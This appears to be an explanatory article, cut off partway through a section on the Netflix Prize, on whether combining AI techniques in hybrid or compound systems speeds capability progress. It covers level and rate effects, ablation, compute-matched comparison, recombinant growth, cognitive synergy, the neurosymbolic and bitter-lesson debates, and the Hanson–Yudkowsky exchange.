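# Does combining different AI techniques in one system speed up capability gains?

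## What counts as a hybrid system, and what counts as faster progress

A hybrid artificial intelligence (AI) system joins two or more techniques that each work alone or that engineers can improve separately. Many of the field's best-known results came from such systems. IBM's quiz-playing machine Watson combined more than a hundred techniques. The Go program AlphaGo joined neural networks to a search through possible moves. Current AI agents join a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) to software tools. A single-method system, by contrast, relies on one technique, which its builders improve with more data, more computation or better training.

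It is an open question whether combining AI techniques makes capabilities grow faster than improving single models does. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) observed in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that leading results increasingly came from systems with several interacting parts, and they expected this to continue even as single models improved. A sceptic can accept those results and still argue that a combination gives only a temporary lead, which lasts until a better single model catches up. Testing either view against history requires definitions of "combination" and "faster", and both are hard to define precisely.

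### Five forms of integration

A technique is a method that produces answers, such as a search procedure, a statistical model or a database lookup, or one that improves whatever produces them, such as a way of training. A component is a technique or module inside a hybrid system. Builders join components in five main ways.

- A pipeline passes the output of each component to the next. Example: a search engine finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them, an arrangement that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.
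- An ensemble puts the same question to several models and merges their outputs. Example: a forecaster averages five weather models. In stacking, a further model learns how to weigh and merge the outputs.
- Search guided by a learned model explores many possible sequences of steps, with a neural network estimating which ones deserve a closer look. Example: AlphaGo.
- A model that calls tools triggers outside software partway through its answer. Example: ChatGPT runs a short program to do a sum. The surrounding software, which supplies the tools, a memory and a loop of steps, is the harness, or scaffold.
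- Several training methods can shape one model. Example: developers of reasoning models first train a network to predict text, then train it by trial and error on problems (reinforcement learning).

The last form is a borderline case. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, describe a compound system as a function f(L, C, D) of its language models L, its other components C and the design D that connects them. They exclude pretraining and fine-tuning on their own because these refine a model without connecting it to other components, so a reasoning model with no tools falls outside their definition. Yet its developers can drop or improve one training method while keeping the others, which is the property that makes hybrids interesting. If such models count, many modern models are hybrids, and "single-method" becomes a matter of degree.

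The border also moves over time, since engineers may build a system from parts and later train it as one. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces this shift in AI agents. In older agents, handwritten logic around the model uses its output to determine what the agent does. In newer ones, the model chooses the agent's actions directly. Early agents got their plans from separate planning programs or carefully written prompts. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to plan, and trained its o3 model to judge when to call a tool. Similarly, Google's first Deep Research product followed an engineered sequence of searches, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned o3 to work out the sequence itself.

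OpenAI's assistant is still a hybrid, though, because it calls a web browser and a search engine that remain outside the network. Training moved only the control logic into the network.

Suppose engineers build a pipeline and train a single model on its successful runs until the model beats the pipeline. Someone who favours single methods will count this as a win, and someone who favours integration will answer that the pipeline produced the training data. The least confusing approach is to classify a system by what runs when it takes the test, and to record the origin of its training data separately.

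### Level effects and rate effects

A hybrid system can have a level effect, which raises performance once without changing the later rate of improvement, or a rate effect, which makes performance improve faster from then on. In a hypothetical field where the best score on a standard test rises by 5 points a year, a hybrid with a level effect might add 10 points when it appears, after which scores keep rising by 5 points a year. A hybrid with a rate effect might add nothing at first but increase the yearly gain to 8 points from then on.

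| Years since the start | No hybrid | Level effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 | 40 |

The table shows points above the starting score. After t years the first hybrid is at 10 + 5t and the second is at 8t, so the second overtakes when 3t = 10, after about 3.3 years. At year three the first still leads by 25 points to 24, so anyone comparing only their scores then would wrongly conclude that it was improving faster.

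A series of one-off jumps is hard to distinguish from a faster rate of progress using test scores alone. Jumps of 10 points every two years, for example, add 5 points a year to the trend. Tests also have ceilings, so a field can seem to slow down simply because few unsolved questions remain.

There is a further trap in the choice of baseline, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the clearest demonstration of it. They studied single language models, but the lesson carries over. Their yardstick is the compute-equivalent gain: how many times less computation a new method needs to match an old one. When they compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network, the gain was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. An advantage that widens with computation looks like a rate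 effect on the calendar, because developers' computing budgets have grown about fourfold a year. Later refinements to the Transformer helped by roughly the same factor at every scale they tested, as a level effect would. (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates gains that are equal at every budget from gains that grow with the budget in much the same way.)

Gundlach and colleagues then considered a series of "mixture-of-experts" Transformers, which send each input to a few specialised sub-networks, with computing budgets that grow each year. Measured against the LSTM, the series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, it is always twice as efficient, so its advantage does not grow. These figures are extrapolated from models of at most 29 million parameters, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. But whatever the exact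 figure, a hybrid that provided a one-time gain can appear to speed up a field's progress if it is compared with an obsolete rival. The fair baseline is the best single-method system of the same date.

### Interaction, and what ablation measures

A hybrid can beat each of its components while the components get in each other's way. Interaction measures how far the gain from two components together exceeds, or falls short of, the sum of their separate gains. Write S(0) for the score with neither component, S(A) and S(B) for the scores with one, and S(AB) for the score with both:

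Interaction = S(AB) − S(A) − S(B) + S(0)

Suppose a system scores 20 with neither component, 40 with A alone, 45 with B alone and 60 with both. A alone adds 20 points and B alone adds 25, so together they would add 45 if their contributions didn't overlap, but they add only 40. The interaction is 60 − 40 − 45 + 20 = −5. The hybrid's builders will advertise its 15-point gain over B alone, even though the two components' contributions partly overlap.

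When an interaction is this close to zero, its sign depends on the scale. The effect of each technique can also be measured as the share of errors it removes, instead of the points it adds. On a test of 100 questions, the bare system makes 80 errors. A leaves 75 per cent of them and B leaves about 69 per cent. If each removed its usual share regardless of the other, about 41 errors would remain. The hybrid makes 40, so on this scale the same four scores give a slightly positive interaction.

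Using the formula requires all four scores, so it takes a factorial experiment, which runs every combination of the components. In *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments*, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) credit Fisher (1935) and Yates (1937) with the seminal work on these designs and call the classical form infeasible at the scale of large online platforms. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so two components make four combinations, ten make 1,024, and a hundred make about 10^30.

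Researchers therefore usually run ablations, in which they remove one component and measure how much the system's performance drops. The computer scientist Allen Newell borrowed the term from biology in the 1970s. In the example above, removing A lowers performance by 15 points and removing B lowers it by 20. These losses sum to 35, although the pair added 40, because each component partly makes up for the other's absence. When the interaction is positive, the losses sum to more than the pair added, because removing one component also makes the other less effective.

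Gundlach and colleagues found an example of the second case when they reverted four features of a modern Transformer to older versions. Reverting each feature separately and multiplying the efficiency losses predicted a 3.55-fold gain from all four, but reverting them together showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. They compare this to a modern car with a Ford Model T engine, which might run worse than the Model T itself did. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because individual training runs put the combined gain at 2.7-fold, while the fitted curves put it at 1.33-fold.

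Even a flawed ablation is better than none, because it gives some evidence of which techniques produced a gain. According to *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), researchers too often propose many changes at once without testing them separately, and sometimes one change turns out to have produced the whole improvement. A "hybrid" of that kind is effectively a single-method system, since its other techniques contributed nothing to the improvement.

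### Lead time

Lead time is how long a hybrid system stays ahead before a single-method system matches its score on the same test. If a hybrid opens a 10-point lead and its builders then stop work, a single-method rival that gains 5 points a year needs two years to catch up. If the builders keep gaining 5 points a year too, the rival never catches up, even though combining methods had only a level effect, meaning it raised the hybrid's score once without speeding up later gains. A short lead time can therefore mean that the single method improved quickly, or just that nobody kept working on the hybrid. If the organisers retire a test before any rival matches the hybrid's score, the results give only a minimum lead time.

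### Matching the computation

When Google launched its Gemini model, it reported a score of 90.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. Zaharia and colleagues point out that Gemini's figure came from 32 sampled answers to each question, which raised doubts about comparing it with a single call to GPT-4. Gemini scored 83.7 per cent, lower than GPT-4, when tested with the simpler prompting method used for GPT-4's figure.

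A compute-matched comparison removes this advantage by giving each system the same amount of computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single language-model agent with five designs for teams of agents that divide up a question, debate it or pool their answers. Each system had the same budget of "thinking tokens", the chunks of text a model writes while it reasons, and the questions required linking several facts. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent correct and the best team design, debate, averaged 38.0. Debate led clearly only at 100 tokens, by 37.0 to 29.0, but that was too few tokens for any of the systems to reason usefully.

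The match was imperfect. Gemini models used their budgets differently under the two arrangements, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the debating team beat the single agent on both question sets at 500 tokens (66.0 to 60.0 and 43.5 to 39.1). However, the budget left out the text that agents read from each other, which should have favoured the teams.

So "the same computation" has no single meaning. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that an experimenter might match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools. Because no experiment can equalise all six, the paper proposes separate tests for crediting and denying a gain. A team gets credit for a gain if it outscores a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resources. The gain is denied if a baseline that used no more of them scored at least as well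 as the team.

He also splits a raw improvement into two parts:

team − single answer = (team − best independent method at the same budget) + (best independent method at the same budget − single answer)

The left bracket is the gain from coordination, and the right bracket is the gain the extra computation would have produced anyway. No one can observe the best possible independent method, so in practice a majority vote stands in for it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this split to an earlier study with 14 pairings of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a plain vote over the five agents' opening answers 74.7 per cent. The debate's apparent gain of 4.5 points combines a 7.6-point gain from sampling five answers with a 3.1-point loss from debating. Across the nine studies he audited, 53 of 123 apparent wins over a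 single answer disappeared once the single model could sample repeatedly.

### Other explanations for a hybrid's lead

Extra computation is the confounder researchers can measure most directly, while larger teams are harder to correct for. Zaharia and colleagues describe engineers who start with an impressive but unreliable demonstration and improve it step by step, so the system's performance reflects their work as well as its components. Removing a component in an ablation does not remove the effect of this work. A single-method system with equal staff might have closed some of the performance gap with the hybrid.

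Hybrids are also especially easy to overtune to one test because they have many settings to adjust, including thresholds, prompts, component weights, and the order of the steps. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) warns that researchers often credit a new architecture with gains that came from data preparation or tuning. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) recommends choosing the test conditions before seeing any results, reporting all of them, and comparing against the strongest reasonable rival; he considers a win over a weak one "worth almost nothing".

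Published results can make combinations look more effective than they are when failed attempts go unreported. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) notes that conference papers often present their results as wins over the previous best, and that differences in tuning and random starting values can change scores by as much as the reported gains. If twenty teams each try a worthless combination on a test where luck typically moves a score by 2 points (one standard deviation), the luckiest team will, on average, see a gain of almost 4 points. If only that team publishes, readers will see one apparently successful hybrid and won't know about the other nineteen attempts.

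## The arguments for and against expecting integration to speed progress

Some advocates of combining AI techniques expect it to speed up all later progress. Others claim only that a combined system currently outperforms its individual parts.

### Recombination

The broadest argument that integration speeds progress comes from the economics of innovation. Most new ideas combine old ones, and n techniques form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten give 45 and twenty give 190. If a steady share of pairs is useful, and engineers can combine each useful pair with other techniques, progress should accelerate.

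Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from combining existing ones. He compared the process to an agricultural research station that cross-pollinates existing plants to get better varieties. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and if 1 per cent of those work, researchers gain about 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds, but then the number of untried pairs jumps from about 1.6 million to 153 million in a single round.

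Weitzman did not conclude that growth would explode, because he thought people's ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones would ultimately limit it. In the essay's example, testing a pair costs $1 million, so the United States could test 21 million pairs a year if it spent its entire 2020 output on research. That is enough to test all of the 1.6 million pairs but only a fraction of the 153 million. Once there are more pairs than the country can pay to test, extra ideas make no difference, and discovery grows only as fast as the research budget.

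An AI laboratory would reach this limit much sooner. If it can test 40 pairs of techniques a year and one pair in 20 works, it will find two useful combinations a year whether it has 10 techniques or 20. More techniques would help only if the laboratory also got faster at testing, or better at guessing which pairs are worth testing.

Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, found it disappointing that combinatorics has "essentially no formal role" in Weitzman's growth rate, and proposed a model in which it matters. Combinations in his model vary in quality, and people use only the best one they have found. Each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or out of it, so there are 2^N possible recipes. In the simplest version, quality follows an exponential distribution, where each extra point of quality makes a recipe rarer by the same factor. The quality of the best of K recipes then grows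 in proportion to the logarithm of K, so the best of all 2^N recipes improves in proportion to N.

In Jones's model, ten AI techniques allow 1,024 recipes and twenty allow 1,048,576, but the best recipe in the larger set is only about twice as good as the best in the smaller set. A field that adds the same number of techniques every year would therefore improve by roughly the same amount every year, even if its researchers evaluated every recipe. Exponential growth requires the number of techniques to grow exponentially too.

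His argument also depends on evaluation being cheap. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* interprets his model as one where researchers sort through the possibilities at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. If every trial used real resources, progress would slow down. In the essay's example, quality follows a normal distribution, and it takes about six attempts to beat a quality of 1 but more than three million to beat a quality of 5.

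AI is probably better suited to recombination than most technologies, because a computer can score many combinations automatically. That advantage shrinks when each combination needs its own training run. The economist Teng also raises the open question of whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas.

### Cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth), has a more specific reason to favour integration. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), he describes a mind with separate kinds of memory for facts, skills, experiences, attention and intentions. Each kind has its own process for creating knowledge, and each process working alone faces an unmanageable number of possibilities. For example, a logical reasoner might have thousands of inferences it could draw next,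 and a memory of similar past situations could narrow them down. Goertzel calls this mutual help "cognitive synergy" and thinks general intelligence with realistic computing resources requires it.

If he is right, a partly built system may look like a failure. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine an AGI that needs ten components. With eight of them it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They admit that real systems won't be this clear-cut, and that different designs might need different components.

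They give no formula, but a simple one shows how the performance of such a system could change. Suppose overall performance is the product of the quality of ten components. When each component is at 80 per cent, the system is at 11 per cent. Raising every component to 90 per cent lifts the system to 35 per cent, and perfecting them takes it to 100 per cent. Equal improvements in the components produce larger and larger improvements in the system, so test scores would rise faster and faster until the system was complete.

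This claim is hard to test because Goertzel and Wigmore also hypothesize that, for any given task, some simpler program beats a partial AGI. They reason that this is partly because a component that must work with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, and they say this matches their experience with OpenCog. If they are right, builders can learn almost nothing from a poor score. Goertzel and Wigmore accept this and advise developers not to worry much about impressive intermediate results, but developers on the wrong track could follow that advice for decades without finding out.

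Readers of their essay suggested solutions. Russell Wallace wanted a test made of many different tasks, because a narrow program could not do well on every one. Goertzel answered that the ranking of systems would depend on how the testers weighted the tasks. Richard Loosemore wanted to see how a system had learned its skills. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skills and have the system reveal them gradually. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, saw a parallel in brain injury, where damage to any of several areas can impair working memory. He also said that researchers studying such injuries divide functions like self-control into many parts that can be impaired separately, which suggests that a damaged brain keeps more of its abilities than the ten-component example would imply.

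Some narrower versions of the hypothesis are testable. If components depend on each other this strongly, factorial experiments should find large positive interactions, and removing almost any component should severely impair the system. The 2017 paper defines synergy in terms of processes that help each other when they get "stuck", and compares the resources needed for different routes to a result. An experimenter could record each time a process stalls, then measure whether it takes fewer resources to continue alone or to get help from another process.

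Language models are some evidence against the strong version. Goertzel and Wigmore listed answering questions about a story among the tests that some researchers thought no narrow system could pass. A single network now does this, and also translates and writes programs. Goertzel could reply that these models still fall short of general intelligence, or that synergy arises inside the network during training. The second reply would keep the idea of synergy but remove the reason for building the components separately.

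### Redesigning a system instead of retraining a model

In their essay on compound systems, Zaharia and colleagues argue that engineers can change a system's design much faster than they can train a new model, and that on some tasks a better design also improves results more per dollar. By this reasoning, a team that wants higher scores soon should work on the design.

Zaharia and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that solves 30 per cent of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35 per cent, while a system that samples many answers from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80 per cent. They cite DeepMind's AlphaCode as a system that works this way.

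How much repeated attempts help depends on how the model fails. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, five attempts would include a correct answer 83 per cent of the time. If the model always solved the same 30 per cent of problems and never the others, repeated attempts would add nothing. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a right answer, which exists for programming but mostly not for legal advice.

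Under the generous assumption, five attempts with the 35 per cent model would succeed 88 per cent of the time, so the better model still helps inside the system. Zaharia and colleagues accept this and expect developers to use both approaches. Their case is strongest between model releases, when a team without a training budget can change only the design. How long the quick gains continue depends on how many good design changes remain and how many old ones still help when a new model arrives.

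Some of their evidence takes cost into account, which matters because hybrids often do better by using more computation. FrugalGPT, a system from their own research, learns which model to use for each query. In the best cases they report, it beat the best single service by 4 per cent at the same cost, or matched its quality for 90 per cent less.

They also give reasons for using compound systems that have little to do with faster progress. A search tool can supply information newer than the training data, a filter can block unwanted outputs, and a company can limit each user to the files they are allowed to see. So compound systems might dominate commercial products even if integration did not speed up progress.

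### Neural networks and symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Neural networks learn well from examples but apply exact rules unreliably. Symbolic programs, which manipulate symbols by fixed rules as algebra or ordinary software does, have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Marcus thinks general intelligence needs both abilities. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, he has argued many times that combining the two approaches is the only way for AI to progress.

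Marcus does not admire every hybrid system. In his 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he listed IBM's Watson among the field's passing fads, alongside expert systems and Bayesian networks. His claim is about which abilities a system needs, so combining a hundred techniques that share a weakness would not satisfy him.

Language models improved greatly after 2022, despite the wall in Marcus's title. He thinks some of that improvement supports his case for hybrids. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he pointed out that these models can write and run program code, which is symbolic. On this reading, developers who had dismissed hybrids later built them.

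Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and long Meta's chief AI scientist, has been Marcus's most persistent opponent. O'Reilly reports that LeCun agrees some fundamental concepts are missing from current AI, but attributes the belief that symbol manipulation is necessary to "a few others". In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), he and the philosopher Jacob Browning accepted that reasoning with symbols is an important ability, but argued that a network might learn it without engineers building it in.

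LeCun accepts systems with many parts. His own proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), has six modules, including one that predicts what will happen in the world and one that chooses actions. He wants error signals to pass between the modules so that they can learn together, and hand-written symbolic rules usually block those signals. In 2025 he, like Marcus, was still arguing that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence.

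Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a symbolic component. If a Python interpreter counts, neurosymbolic systems are already everywhere and Marcus is right, but about a less interesting claim than he first intended. If the symbolic machinery has to be part of the reasoning itself, tool use is little evidence for his view. A useful experiment would compare the same model with and without the symbolic tool, using the same amount of computation. The results would support Marcus if the tool's performance advantage persisted as models improved, and LeCun if it disappeared.

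### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against relying on clever combinations is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a general method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

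The lesson is bitter because the researchers' knowledge was real and brought short-term gains. Sutton thought that building this knowledge into programs could do lasting harm, since it makes them more complicated and less able to benefit from computation.

The record is less one-sided over shorter periods. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, describes the field alternating between general-purpose methods and hand-coded knowledge. General-purpose methods came first, in the 1960s and 1970s, and expert systems full of hand-coded knowledge easily surpassed them in the 1980s. General methods such as deep learning won in the 2010s with more data and faster processors. Sutton can treat the 1980s as a temporary lead for hand-coded knowledge, but a lead of two or three decades matters to anyone choosing a method now.

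The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the winning systems had always depended on human ingenuity. People designed the convolutional networks that transformed image recognition, and built in the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. AI100 calls Brooks's position something of a turnaround, because he became known for producing intelligent behaviour with simple methods.

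Sutton's argument counts less against hybrids than people often assume. He recommends two general methods, search and learning, and would approve of a hybrid that combines them. He objects to relying on human knowledge that stays fixed while computation grows. By his reasoning, a hybrid could keep its lead if all its parts improve with computation, but should lose it if it depends on hand-written rules.

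The bitter lesson is not automatically an argument for large language models either. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also build in human knowledge, in the form of text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had argued for such systems earlier that year in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. A language model without tools could therefore be a single-method system and still, according to the bitter lesson, be overtaken by methods that rely less on human knowledge.

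### Integration costs and overlapping gains

Ten techniques form 45 possible pairs, and each pair could interfere as well as combine usefully. Engineers can avoid most of this interference by making every component communicate through one shared format, which needs only ten connections. But the components can then exchange only what the format allows, which may rule out the close cooperation Goertzel has in mind.

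Zaharia and colleagues favour compound systems but acknowledge that they are hard to design, optimise and operate. The designers of even a simple system that retrieves documents and writes an answer must choose a retriever, a language model, and perhaps a method for rewriting queries or checking the output. If the answer must arrive within 100 milliseconds, they must also divide that time among the parts. The parts work best when engineers tune them to each other. Training can adjust all of a single network at once, but it cannot send error signals through a search engine or a code interpreter in the same way. After launch, engineers have to trace faults through a varying number of steps, and a combination such as a chatbot with a content filter can create security risks that the model alone did not have.

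Better tools can reduce the work of tuning these systems. DSPy, which came from the same research group as the essay, automatically adjusts the instructions and examples given to each language-model step to improve a chosen target, such as accuracy on a set of examples. A person still has to choose the system's parts and the target.

Even components that work together perfectly add fewer points as more are added. If a system makes 80 errors on 100 questions and each new component halves the remaining errors, the first adds 40 points, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5. Later gains are smaller still if two components correct the same errors. Improvements to a single model also have fewer errors left to correct over time, so diminishing gains are no reason to prefer a single model. But builders can't assume that later additions will help as much as their first combination did, and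 they have a practical reason to stop when the next component would cost more to maintain than its extra points are worth.

### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machine intelligence would transform the world by about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. In their view, understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because researchers have only begun to understand it.

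Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow down. They described a "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They also called existing AI programs brittle, meaning that they fail outside the narrow area they were built for. They wrote that a medical program might hold detailed knowledge of the body but be unable to infer that a tightrope walker has a good sense of balance.

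They were more open to integration than this suggests. They wrote that researchers had generally failed to get broad ability by joining narrow systems, but that Watson's success showed the approach might still have promise. Goertzel took a similar view that year. In *Watson*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that the machine was much closer to a supercharged search engine than to a general intelligence, but that its technologies would probably play some part in one.

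Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed, and had cited only a 2001 essay. He disputed the claim that software lags behind hardware, citing a report by the US President's science advisers on a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after fifteen years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Against the brake, he argued that the brain is simpler than it looks. The genome holds only about 50 million bytes after compression, he reasoned, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns.

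The planning example shows that software can improve extremely fast on one well-defined problem. Allen and Greaves had not really denied this. They doubted that software could improve as fast across a broad range of problems, and developments since then have weakened their case. A commenter in the 2011 forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* suspected that strong AI would not be far off once an AI could work out the tightrope walker's balance. Current language models make that inference easily, and their developers did not need a detailed theory of the brain to build them.

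This result counts against the complexity brake, but it gives little support to the idea that integration speeds progress, because most of the new breadth came from training one kind of network on far more text. The same result would be strong evidence for combining techniques if developers had reached it by connecting more and more narrow systems like those inside Watson.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

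The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about what intelligence is made of. They debated it at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, and their exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very suddenly.)

Hanson thinks a mind is powerful because it contains many useful tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single team is likely to invent most of them. Many developers will each contribute a few, then copy, buy or license the rest, much as firms in an economy do. He therefore expects progress to be broad and fairly smooth, with no project getting far ahead of the others.

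Yudkowsky expects a few deep insights to matter much more than a large collection of techniques. He points to human evolution, where a fairly small set of changes to an ape brain produced a species that could build rockets, in too little time for thousands of separate new tools to evolve. A project that found the right principles might therefore get far ahead of rivals with more techniques, particularly if its system could then improve its own design.

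Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, when a new version of DeepMind's Go program learned without human games and had a simpler design than its predecessor. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that architecture matters more than accumulated parts. Hanson replied that a system can do well at one narrow task with few tools, and that this reveals little about how many tools a general intelligence would need.

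Language models weaken Hanson's reply, since one architecture and one main training task turned out to support very broad abilities. The Transformer's widening advantage in the study by Gundlach and colleagues also weakens it. Hanson was more accurate about how the industry would develop. Several companies stayed near the frontier and copied each other's methods, and no project with a secret insight left the others behind. Yudkowsky could be right about what intelligence consists of and Hanson about how evenly it spreads.

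### What the arguments predict

Most of these writers did not use the terms "level effect", "rate effect" and "lead time", so the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Level effect | Rate effect | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination (Weitzman) | A gain from each pair that works | Only while researchers can test more combinations | No clear prediction |
| Cognitive synergy (Goertzel) | Small until most components are in place, then very large | A sharp rise near completion | Long, once the system is complete |
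| Compound systems (Zaharia and colleagues) | Immediate, and large on some tasks | Faster gains between model releases | Long, if builders adopt each new model |
| Neurosymbolic AI (Marcus) | Large on tasks that need exact rules | Gains continue where networks alone stall | Lasting on those tasks |
| Learned reasoning (LeCun) | Modest for hand-written symbolic parts | None from those parts | Short, once networks learn the ability |
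| The bitter lesson (Sutton) | Real for built-in human knowledge | Slower progress later, unless every part benefits from computation | Ends as computation gets cheaper |
| Integration costs | Smaller with each added component | Falls as the system becomes harder to change | Short, if upkeep takes over |
| Complexity brake (Allen and Greaves) | Possible within a narrow area | Progress slows as understanding deepens | No clear prediction |
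| Accelerating returns (Kurzweil) | No clear prediction | Progress speeds up whichever method is in use | No clear prediction |
| Many small parts (Hanson) | Many small gains | Steady progress without a sudden jump | Short, because rivals copy |
| A few deep insights (Yudkowsky) | Small for most combinations, large for a rare insight | Very fast if a system improves itself | Long for whoever finds the insight |

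Sutton, like Zaharia and colleagues, would expect a well-made hybrid to beat the single models of its day, so that result cannot settle their disagreement. Their predictions differ once a better model arrives. If computation is what matters, the new model should match the old hybrid, and adding hand-built parts to it should help little. If system design has lasting value, a hybrid rebuilt around the new model should beat that model by a similar margin again. Researchers therefore need to measure lead time separately for the original hybrid and its updated successors.

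## The Netflix Prize, 2006 to 2009

The Netflix Prize was a contest to predict how people would rate films. Netflix opened it in October 2006 and offered $1 million to a team that could beat its prediction program, Cinematch, by 10 per cent. Over the next three years teams combined more and more models, while the task, the data and the error measure stayed the same. That makes the contest an unusually clean test of whether combining models speeds up progress, although it mostly tests one simple form of integration, the ensemble.

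### The task and the target

Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. It withheld another 2.8 million ratings for the teams to predict. After each submission, Netflix told the team its error on half of these, the quiz set. Netflix used the other half, the test set, to pick the winner, and kept those scores secret so that nobody could tune a program to them.

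The error measure was the root-mean-square error (RMSE). To calculate it for n predictions p and actual ratings y, square each error, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √[((p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²) / n]

If one prediction is off by half a star and another by a star and a half, the average squared error is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25, and its square root, the RMSE, is 1.12. This is higher than the plain average error of 1 because squaring gives the larger mistake more weight.

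A program that predicts each film's average rating for every user gets an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz set. Cinematch got 0.9514, so the target was 0.8563. The test set was slightly harder, and the target there was 0.8572. The scores below are quiz scores unless marked otherwise, and lower is better.

### The models that teams combined

Neighbourhood methods predict a customer's rating of a film from that customer's ratings of similar films. Two films count as similar if people who rated both tended to rate them alike. Koren and Bell, two of the eventual winners, wrote in a survey that these methods had dominated the field before matrix factorization became a first choice.

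Matrix factorization starts from a baseline rating. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) gives the example of a critical customer, Joe, and the film *Titanic*. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than that, and Joe usually gives 0.3 less, then the baseline is 3.9. The method then learns a list of numbers for each film and each customer. One number in the film's list might reflect how romantic the film is, and the matching number in Joe's list how much he likes romance. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products gives the adjustment to the baseline for Joe's tastes.

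A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a neural network with one layer of units for the films and a second, hidden layer. It learns patterns in the hidden layer that reproduce the ratings a customer has given, and uses them to predict the missing ratings.

Teams also chained these methods together. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, report that an RBM scored 0.9136 alone. When they trained a neighbourhood method to predict the RBM's errors, the pair scored 0.8904.

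### Why averaging reduces error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much an ensemble gains from averaging. For any single prediction:

ensemble's squared error = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the ensemble

In the proof, a member's error is its difference from the ensemble plus the ensemble's error. When that sum is squared and averaged over the members, the cross term vanishes because the members' differences from their average add up to zero.

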